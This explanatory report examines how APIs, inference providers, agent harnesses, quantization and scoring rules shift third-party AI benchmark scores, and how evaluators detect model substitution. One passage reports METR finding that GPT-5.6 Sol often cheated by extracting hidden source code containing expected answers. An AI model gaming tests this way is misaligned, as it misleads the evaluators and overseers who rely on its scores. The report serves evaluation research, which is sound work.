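# How API endpoints, tool-call formats and agent software change third-party measurements of AI capability

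## What stands between a model and its test score?

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test that someone other than the model's developer runs and reports. The evaluator usually runs a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and publishes the result as a single number, such as a percentage. That number depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model, just as a lap time depends on the driver and the track as well as the car, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the model alone.

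A language model on its own is a very large set of trained numbers, called weights. Running the model means combining those numbers with input text to produce more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Other software has to pose the task, carry the text to the computers that hold the weights, run any program the model calls and mark the result. Any of this software can raise or lower the score while the weights stay the same.

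Evaluators also differ in their access to model weights. Anyone can download and host the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so most outsiders can reach those models only over a network, through machines they do not control.

### The path of a request

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can fix a software bug. The evaluator's script takes a bug report from the benchmark and adds instructions to form the prompt. These instructions can be worded in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, compared four popular code libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Two used almost the same instructions, and the other two each had their own wording. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each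 token, ranged from 0 in one library to 1 in another.

The script hands the prompt to a harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. The harness, often called a scaffold, contains the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory, the retries and the stopping rule. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for the text the model sees at each step, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and state, and a layer that checks the work. A change to any of these parts can change the result. One clear example is the token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt at a task. An agent that reaches the limit halfway through a repair fails the task, even if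 another ten minutes of work would have finished it.

The harness sends its messages to an API endpoint, the network address and settings through which software sends requests to a hosted model. Endpoints differ between companies, so many evaluators avoid writing separate code for each one by using a gateway, an intermediary service or library that passes requests to many hosts through one interface. A gateway can fail to pass on settings correctly. Epoch AI found that the host Amazon Bedrock did not get the correct reasoning-effort setting from the gateway OpenRouter, so a model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

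Requests to an endpoint are answered by an inference provider, a company that hosts the model, whether or not it trained it. The provider chooses the hardware, the software that runs the weights and the maximum length of an answer. In Epoch AI's trials, some providers cut answers off below the length they advertised, and a scorer will normally mark an incomplete answer as wrong. The model name in the request also matters, because some names can point to a newer version a month later. Careful evaluators request a pinned snapshot, a dated version that the developer promises not to change.

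The model receives messages and tool descriptions as one continuous text. The provider's software produces this text using a chat template, which specifies how to join the parts and mark where each begins and ends. During training, the model saw those markers in one particular arrangement. If a provider uses an outdated template, the text is laid out differently from anything in the model's training, and its answers can get worse without an error message that would let the evaluator notice the problem.

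The model then generates its reply. This step is partly random at any temperature above zero, so two identical requests can produce one right answer and one wrong one. Epoch AI therefore runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and averages the results.

For the bug fix, the reply will probably contain a tool call, which is structured output that specifies a program to run, such as a search or a shell command. A parser finds the tool call in the reply and turns it into a real command. If the model writes the call in a format the parser does not recognize, no command runs, even if the step was sensible. If the parser succeeds, the harness runs the command in a sealed-off computing environment, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. One repair can take dozens of these round trips, so small faults add up. If one trip in a hundred ended the attempt,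 an agent that needed fifty trips would finish only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the 50th power). Some harnesses retry failed steps, which reduces this effect.

When the agent stops, the scorer marks the work. For code, it runs a set of tests. For multiple-choice questions, it searches the reply for a letter, and for free-form answers, a second language model often grades the reply. The marking rule can change the result greatly, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success,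 and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect setup leaves some luck in the score. The 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond are a small sample of all the hard science questions that someone could have written, and a different 198 would have produced a somewhat different percentage. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent of one another, the standard error of its accuracy is

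√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.16/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. (A rise from 60% to 66% is six percentage points.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, to either side, so it runs from roughly 74% to 86%. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

Comparing two scores is harder, because chance affects both. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch AI concluded that the differences were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a standard error of about 4.2 points for the difference between two such scores. A six-point gap is only 1.4 times that. The calculation slightly overstates the standard error, because both settings were tested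 on the same questions and some of the chance variation cancels out. An evaluator who compares the answers question by question can detect smaller differences.

Other gaps are too large for chance to explain. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings. Adding questions would not have closed it. If a setup truncates one answer in ten, for example, a larger benchmark makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by truncation.

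### Three questions behind one score

Whether a setting is "wrong" depends on what the evaluator is trying to learn, and people use test scores to answer at least three different questions.

An evaluator may want to know the best performance a model's weights can produce. A government worried about a model helping someone break into a power grid needs to know this, because a serious attacker will try to get the most out of the model, and so the evaluator must too. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts and tools, larger token budgets or versions of the model that refuse less. Under-elicitation means failing to reach that level of performance. Developers sometimes help by supplying or testing special versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a simulated influence campaign that Anthropic ran with a "helpful-only"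 variant, which had reduced safety training.

A company that plans to build software on a particular endpoint wants to know how that endpoint performs with its usual settings, length limits and outages. A truncated answer is a relevant result for this company, but a fault in the test for someone measuring the model's weights.

Parents, consumer regulators and journalists mostly want to know what a product's users encounter. A product interface is the consumer application around a model, such as the ChatGPT or Claude website, that those users go through. It adds hidden instructions and filters, and it may send different questions to different models.

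In an invented example, three evaluators put the same 100 questions about laboratory virology to the same model. The first obtains a version that does not refuse, gives it a search tool and spends two weeks improving the prompts. The model gets 70 right. The second uses the public endpoint unchanged and reports 52, because the model refuses 12 questions it could have answered and the length limit cuts off 6 more. The third types the questions into the consumer website, where a filter blocks another 22, and reports 30. All three did their work properly. But a security agency that took 30 as the limit of the model's knowledge would badly underestimate what a group with stolen weights could learn, and a newspaper that reported 70 as what a teenager with a free account can get would overestimate it just as badly.

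Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. This is a reasonable way to study the model's own tendencies, but the results are a poor guide to the behavior customers will see.

### Who the evaluators are and what access they get

Outside evaluators in 2026 range from government departments to reporters with a subscription. METR, one of the best known, is funded by donations and a little contract income. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers and the other three with no company involvement. Those three all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and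 Qwen, whose weights anyone could download.

Evaluators who partner with a developer usually get brief API access before release. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI gave METR more for GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own Codex harness. In exchange, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR understood that review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. The model that evaluators test may also differ slightly from the one customers get. The findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR (2026) published on November 9 were observations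 from September 23 about a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early".

Some evaluators now get more access inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late to catch dangers that arise during development. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like" access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program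 but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described it as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests open-weight and closed models, often before release. It has no legal power to demand them, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, and depends on developers' goodwill. Its access looked uncertain in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with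 the institute. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and providers on quality, speed and price, mostly test released models through the endpoints that paying customers use. The developer's own endpoint is the natural reference for how a model should perform, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, which is a problem for anyone with secret test questions. Academics use the same public endpoints or run open-weight models on their own machines, where they control the whole setup. Journalists usually type their prompts into the product itself.

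Many people rely on the results of third-party tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 cites external testing as consistent with its own finding that the model had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. OpenAI uses independent evaluations to supplement the tests under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR advises the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting METR's time-horizon graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Laws may soon rely on such tests too. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by outside evaluators, as reported in CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and lawmakers are still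 learning about the pitfalls.

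## Does the same open model score the same at every API provider?

Twenty companies may sell access to a popular open-weight model under the same name. An evaluator who cannot run the model on their own machines has to pick one of these providers, and the choice can greatly change the score. In the worst published cases, a model's score at one provider was less than half its score at another on the same questions. Scores at most providers are much closer than that, and the very low ones come mainly from lost or shortened answers.

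### Epoch AI's provider experiment

Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open-weight models, changing only the provider. The models were gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B Instruct, and two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider. It said 8 to 32 are usual for this kind of benchmark, but it chose four to save money. OpenRouter paid for the requests that went through its gateway, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

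Every model's score varied by provider, though by different amounts. GLM-4.6's scores varied very widely. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart of 15 providers, in which Together and Fireworks' own API scored about 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Chance cannot explain the 40-point gap. All the providers answered the same 198 questions, so the only random variation is between runs. For a score near 80%, the standard error is at most 1.4 percentage points for a four-run average and at most 2 points for the difference between two providers. The 40-point gap is about twenty times that last figure. A three-point gap between two providers in the middle of the chart could easily be due to chance.

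Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, which made the low scores lower. For its public benchmarking hub, it clears all errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. Epoch AI considers the harsher rule reasonable for comparing providers, since a customer whose request fails gets no answer. But a result below 40% under this rule is not Epoch AI's estimate of what GLM-4.6 can do.

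Epoch AI also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, a test in which the model acts as a customer-service agent and a second model plays the customer. Epoch AI used GLM-4.6 from the same provider for both roles, so a fault at that provider could disrupt either side of the conversation.

### How each fault lowers a score

Rate-limit errors were the most damaging for GLM-4.6. A provider refuses requests when too many arrive in a short time, so the question never reaches the model and the evaluator records a zero. Epoch AI saw these errors especially through OpenRouter, mainly at GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow and Fireworks.

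These errors were probably not independent, because a client that has exceeded a limit and tries again a few seconds later is usually still over it. If they had been independent, retrying should have removed most of them. With a 10% chance of failure per request, all four attempts would fail for only one question in 10,000. For one question in ten to remain unanswered after four attempts, 56% of all requests would have to fail.

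Epoch AI found empty or cut-off answers at AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks via OpenRouter, even though the model had not reached its output limit. Fireworks' own API was one of the two best for GLM-4.6, so the same company could look excellent or faulty depending on whether requests went through a gateway. Empty answers also lower a score more than guesses do, because guesses are right a quarter of the time.

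An evaluator's software may not recognize these failures. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied providers of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. It found failed requests that returned status code 200, the web's standard signal for success, with either an empty reply or an error message. A harness that checks only the status code won't retry such a request, so the scorer receives an empty answer and marks it wrong. Li and colleagues describe both problems as very frequent but publish no counts, and they did not measure how often the models answered correctly. Several of them work for AI Ping, which collected the data and routes customers' requests between providers, so they have an interest in showing that providers differ.

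Output limits can also lower scores, because reasoning models write out long working before they answer and a limit can end the reply before the answer appears. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off below their advertised limits, even when Epoch AI requested more tokens. Early cutoffs probably affect hard questions most, because these tend to need the longest working. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, so it dropped providers with lower limits from that comparison, including Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras. Its results for gpt-oss-120b therefore leave out some of the endpoints that would probably have scored worst.

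A few answers exceeded Epoch AI's ten-minute timeout. A timeout can lower a slow provider's accuracy score even when the weights are the same. At 50 tokens a second, a model can write only 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, which is fewer than gpt-oss-120b sometimes needs. In rare cases, a model also repeated part of its answer until it reached the output limit.

Losing the reasoning-effort setting produces no error. Epoch AI noticed this fault on Amazon Bedrock because gpt-oss-120b scored the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who tested only the high setting would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

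Microsoft's Azure had a similar problem in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported a test of gpt-oss-120b by Artificial Analysis on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Over 32 runs at high effort, the median score was 93.3% at six providers and 80% at Azure. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure's old version of vLLM, a program for serving models, ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure also scored 93.3%.

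### Counting an error as a wrong answer

Suppose a model would answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but 10% of requests fail and the evaluator counts them as wrong. If the failures strike at random, the model gets 80% of the remaining 90% right, and the measured accuracy is

0.80 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.72, or 72%.

The eight-point loss is larger than many gaps between competing models. An evaluator who knows the failure rate can recover the original 80% by dividing 72% by 0.9. By the same arithmetic, if an 80% model scores only 40% at a provider, that provider must be losing half the answers.

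Leaving failed requests out of the calculation gives the right result only if the failures are random. Suppose a model gets 95% of a test's 60 easy questions right and 57.5% of its 40 hard ones, so its true accuracy is 80%. If ten of the hard questions fail because their answers are too long, the model gets about 74 right. Counting the failures as wrong gives 74%, and leaving them out gives 82.5%, because the remaining questions are easier on average. It is safest to repeat failed requests until they succeed, as Epoch AI does for its published scores, although this doesn't help if the provider's output limit is too low for the answer.

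Counting failed requests as wrong answers can reverse a provider's standing. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put DeepInfra's accuracy at 98% of a correctly hosted copy's. In Artificial Analysis' separate speed and reliability tests, 31.6% of DeepInfra's requests failed. If requests failed that often during a benchmark and counted as wrong answers, DeepInfra would drop to about 67%. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* page counts only successful runs. OpenRouter treats a large gap between providers of the same model as a sign of a misconfigured endpoint, but a provider that often refuses requests can still score well under its rule.

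### Lower precision and different software

A provider can also change the model itself, usually by quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 100 gigabytes at 8 bits and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. With a smaller model, the hardware has less data to move for each token, so the provider can serve it faster and more cheaply.

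Quantization rounds the model's weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. As a result, many distinct weights become equal. Providers reduce the error by storing a separate scale for each small block of weights. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. This rarely matters in a short answer, but in thousands of tokens of mathematical working, one different token can lead to a different result.

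Some models are clearly compressed too much. CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models, scored 36.7% on the August 2025 mathematics test. In a press release that Willison found, the company claimed that its models kept their original accuracy while costing 50% to 80% less to run.

Scores can also differ because providers use different inference engines, the programs that load the weights and compute the answers. Two common ones are vLLM and SGLang, and some providers run private versions. Engines may add up the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the result and occasionally the next token. How a provider splits a model across several chips also has a measurable effect, though Epoch AI describes it as small. These differences should mostly make scores vary without consistently lowering them. An engine can also have a bug, as Azure's did.

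Evaluators can often tell rounding from faults by looking at the replies. Errors and empty answers appear in the logs, and truncation and reduced reasoning show up as shorter output. Artificial Analysis (2026) used this approach for its Endpoint Accuracy Index, launched in August. It hosts a reference copy of the official weights, runs the same tests on that copy and on each provider's endpoint, and reports the endpoint's accuracy as a percentage of the reference copy's. For both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many output tokens as the reference copy, which rounding alone is unlikely to explain. On a set of very hard academic questions, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high as the reference copy. For gpt-oss-120b, how providers handled tool calls also separated good endpoints from bad ones.

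An endpoint's precision label alone is a poor guide to its score. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists three endpoints as 4-bit. The Japanese edition of the page, *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, shows that they reached 100% (Nebius), 98% (Parasail) and 73% (DeepInfra) of the reference score on the index. Scaleway, which has no low-precision label, reached 75%. Four-bit weights can therefore match the reference, so DeepInfra's lower score was probably due to something else or to a worse rounding method.

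Some providers do not disclose the numerical precision at which they run a model. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website where the public compares anonymous models. They tried to avoid heavily quantized versions but could not always see or control what providers served, and warned that some might use 8-bit or lower precision without saying so. An evaluator can measure the effect of precision alone by running the same weights at two precisions on the same machine and inference engine. If the endpoint belongs to someone else, the evaluator can instead run a statistical test on its outputs.

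### Token Arena's 19 endpoints

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b. Their scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 (a gap of 4.8 points) on a composite of nine benchmarks, and from 41.5% to 51.0% (9.5 points) on AIME 2025. On a set of programming problems, the gap was 5.7 points. The abstract gives a maximum gap of 12.5 points, which does not match the paper's own minimum and maximum.

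Gao and colleagues attribute the AIME gap to numerical precision. Six endpoints that providers sold as 8-bit or "Turbo" averaged 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than 13 endpoints the paper classes as 16-bit, and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test. The two groups did not differ on simpler general-knowledge tests.

The design does not properly separate these differences from noise. Gao and colleagues give no error bars for accuracy. They do calculate uncertainty for an overall ranking score, but that score mixes quality with speed, price and reliability. On a 30-problem exam, a model that gets about 46% right has a standard error of up to 9.1 points in a single run. If all 19 endpoints were identical, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would still be about 3.7 standard errors, much larger than the gap between two typical endpoints. With fewer than about a dozen runs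 per endpoint, luck alone could produce a gap of 9.5 points.

The comparison by precision is stronger, because averaging over 13 and 6 endpoints removes much of the random variation. A 9-point difference would be about twice the standard error even with one run each. But the scores of the 13 endpoints are suspiciously close. If the range and the averages are both correct, those endpoints averaged at least 50.5% and none scored above 51.0%. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 13 separately hosted copies would normally agree that closely only after hundreds of runs each.

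OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already at 4 bits, as the reference settings in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* show, so storing them at 16 bits adds no information and storing them at 8 bits should lose very little. If the "Turbo" endpoints really are worse, the cause may be lower-precision arithmetic or some other shortcut rather than how the weights are stored. The Token Arena scores are also strangely low. The best endpoint got 51% on AIME 2025, while most providers in the August 2025 test got 93.3% with the same model. A lower reasoning setting or a tight output limit could explain this, and either would affect the scores far more than the choice of endpoint does.

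Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their main claim would fail if the differences were within measurement noise, and they released their data so that others can check. Until someone does, the spreads they reported, 4.8 and 9.5 points, are not reliable estimates of the effect of changing providers.

Artificial Analysis' index is better designed for this purpose. The company repeats its three tests 3, 10 and 25 times and calculates a 95% confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in its own reference. It calls an endpoint different only if that interval excludes 100% of the reference score. It also chose especially hard questions, partly to expose faults, so the losses it finds may be larger than on an ordinary benchmark.

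### New models and repaired endpoints

Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. A new model can come with a new chat template, tool-call format or internal design, and inference engines need code for each. The first version of that code often has bugs, and even specialists run into them. To host Meta's model Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis used a development version of SGLang and added a separate fix for reading tool calls. Demand may also exceed a provider's capacity in the first weeks, which would cause more rate-limit errors.

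After a model's release, providers fix bugs and add capacity. Li and colleagues compared the first and last weeks of their data for several models and found that the wait for the first token generally became shorter. Readers want scores for a new model immediately, so evaluators often test it when its endpoints are least reliable.

Scores for gpt-oss-120b show how quickly a provider's result can go out of date. The first two columns of scores below are median AIME 2025 scores that Willison reported five days apart in August 2025. The last column is the accuracy that Artificial Analysis measured on its index in November 2026, as a percentage of its reference copy's accuracy. The index uses different tests, so the values in the last column can't be compared with the others, but the order of the providers can.

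| Provider | AIME 2025, 15 August 2025 | AIME 2025, 20 August 2025 | Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Nebius (Base) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
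| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% | 78% |

Azure and Groq improved within days. Amazon rose from near the bottom to the top, while Together AI fell from the leading group to second from last. Amazon's weights cannot be better than the official ones, so its 104% probably reflects luck or slightly different settings, and differences of a few points on this index probably mean little.

Age explains only part of the difference. By November 2026 gpt-oss-120b was more than a year old, and two large companies still served it at about four-fifths of the reference accuracy. Providers were doing better with GLM-5.3, a much newer model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* has accuracy results for 25 endpoints, of which 22 reached 95% to 99% of the reference. The other three reached 77%, 73% and 67%. Price would not have helped an evaluator avoid them, because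 the endpoint at 67% was the most expensive, at $34.52 per task, and the cheapest, at $0.45, reached 96%.

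## How can an evaluator tell which model an endpoint is serving?

An API request includes a model name, and the provider promises to answer with that model, but nothing in the reply proves that it did. The provider may be running a compressed copy or a newer version. It may also be running a cheaper model and charging for the expensive one, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. Even an honest provider's answers can differ from the developer's, for example because its chat template is out of date.

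Asking the model to name itself does not help, because a hidden instruction can make any model call itself GPT-5 (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*). A benchmark score is weak evidence too, because different models can score alike. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured 44.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 42.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. An evaluator who ran only that benchmark would have missed a swap between the two. The gap was wider on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3%.

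Researchers have developed better checks, which differ in what the evaluator needs and in which changes they can detect.

### Comparing samples of text

Some of a model's possible answers are more likely than others, and those probabilities differ between models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The evaluator takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia, has a trusted copy of the model continue each one ten times, and has the endpoint do the same. The evaluator then compares pairs of continuations of the same passage by counting the positions where both have the same character. The test statistic is

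D = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).

If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose the prompt asks for a number, and two answers count as similar only if they are identical. The trusted copy answers "7" 60% of the time and "3" 40% of the time, while the endpoint answers "7" 30% of the time and "3" 70% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.52, two from the endpoint with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.46. D is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, so here it is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

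D can also differ from zero by chance. To find out by how much, the evaluator pools the two samples, randomly splits the pool into two new samples many times, and recalculates D each time. If the original D is larger than 95% of the recalculated values, the evaluator concludes that the endpoint differs from the trusted copy.

In simulations with ten continuations per passage, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for copies that had been compressed or watermarked. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to text. The test always detected swaps between model families, but for some pairs of Llama models it detected only about three-quarters of swaps. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's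 weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

A cheaper test asks the model to pick from a few fixed answers, such as numbers or colors. Models have favorites even when asked to choose at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed five such questions and 250 requests per audit. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. But the same model sometimes failed the test when its settings or hidden instructions changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish a substituted model from the right model running with different tools or serving software.

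### Checking each token against a local copy

An evaluator who has the weights can run a more precise check with Token-DiFR, the method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). It checks each token in the context of the provider's own preceding text, so a difference in one token does not carry over to later checks. Regenerating an answer and comparing the two texts does not work well, because tiny rounding differences can change one token and everything after it. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

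The evaluator requests answers at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the token with the highest score. The evaluator then runs each prompt and answer through a local copy of the model, which produces a score for every possible token at every position. At each position, the evaluator measures the gap between the local copy's highest score and its score for the provider's token. The gap is zero if the provider's token is also the local copy's first choice. A gap of 0.1 probably comes from rounding, whereas a gap of 5 suggests a more serious cause. The evaluator limits the effect of extreme gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

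Above temperature zero, the choice also depends on random noise. In the common sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software adds noise g, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score ℓ and chooses the token with the highest total. If the evaluator's preferred token is a and the provider's is b, the gap becomes

(ℓₐ + T·gₐ) − (ℓᵦ + T·gᵦ).

This works only if both sides generate the same noise, so the provider has to accept a random seed from the evaluator and use a known sampling method.

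In most honest setups, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could distinguish 4-bit copies of a model from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler compression, which stored only the model's intermediate results at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 prompts, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to that of a local full-precision copy. SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Karvonen and colleagues therefore warn that a high score means the specification is different,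 not that the model is worse. An evaluator could test whether the template explains the gap by running the local copy with the older template, but the study did not try this.

A dishonest provider could pass the test by serving the correct model only at temperature zero. Outsiders also cannot use Token-DiFR to check a closed model, because the method requires the model's weights.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

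*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions about obscure facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change from one attempt to the next. Between these extremes are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, which can be right or wrong, and other models often don't. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.

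The evaluator first has the developer's endpoint generate hundreds of such facts and keeps those it repeats under slightly different settings. The evaluator can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The evaluator then asks the developer's endpoint the remaining questions again to measure how often its answers change. Finally, the evaluator asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and tests whether its answers differ from the developer's endpoint's original answers more often than the repeated answers did.

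For Claude Opus 4.6, the first set had 681 questions, and the model's answers differed from its earlier ones on 4.3% of them. To allow for uncertainty in that figure, KBF uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 6.4%, as the expected mismatch rate. It flags an endpoint if that rate would produce at least as many mismatches as observed less than 5% of the time. An endpoint advertised as Opus 4.6 therefore fails when roughly 8% of its answers don't match.

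In tests on 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the original model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged models, or in 28 more in September 2026. Having no false alarms in these 44 tests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. Even for GPT-6 Astra, an audit cost $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

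KBF flagged none of nine compressed copies, so it is suited to identifying a model but not to checking its precision. It also missed 13 of 85 swaps to a more expensive model, because a stronger model can often reproduce the facts that a weaker one can. Fang and colleagues consider such upgrades unlikely because a reseller would lose money on them, but an unannounced upgrade distorts an evaluator's measurement as much as a downgrade does.

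Fang and colleagues also compared KBF with Model Equality Testing and with LLMmap, a tool that matches a model's answers to a library of known models. The changed settings were six combinations of role instructions, temperature and added documents.

| Test | False alarms, ordinary settings | False alarms, changed settings | Swaps caught, changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
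| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |

KBF's developers ran this comparison and chose its conditions. Model Equality Testing tests for any change in the text, so a new role instruction should trigger it. This is useful when the whole setup has to stay the same, but it is a drawback if the evaluator only wants to know which model is answering.

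### Resellers that serve something else

Some companies resell access to closed models in countries where the developers do not offer it, and do not disclose where they send the requests. Zhang and colleagues call these services "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check with LLMmap.

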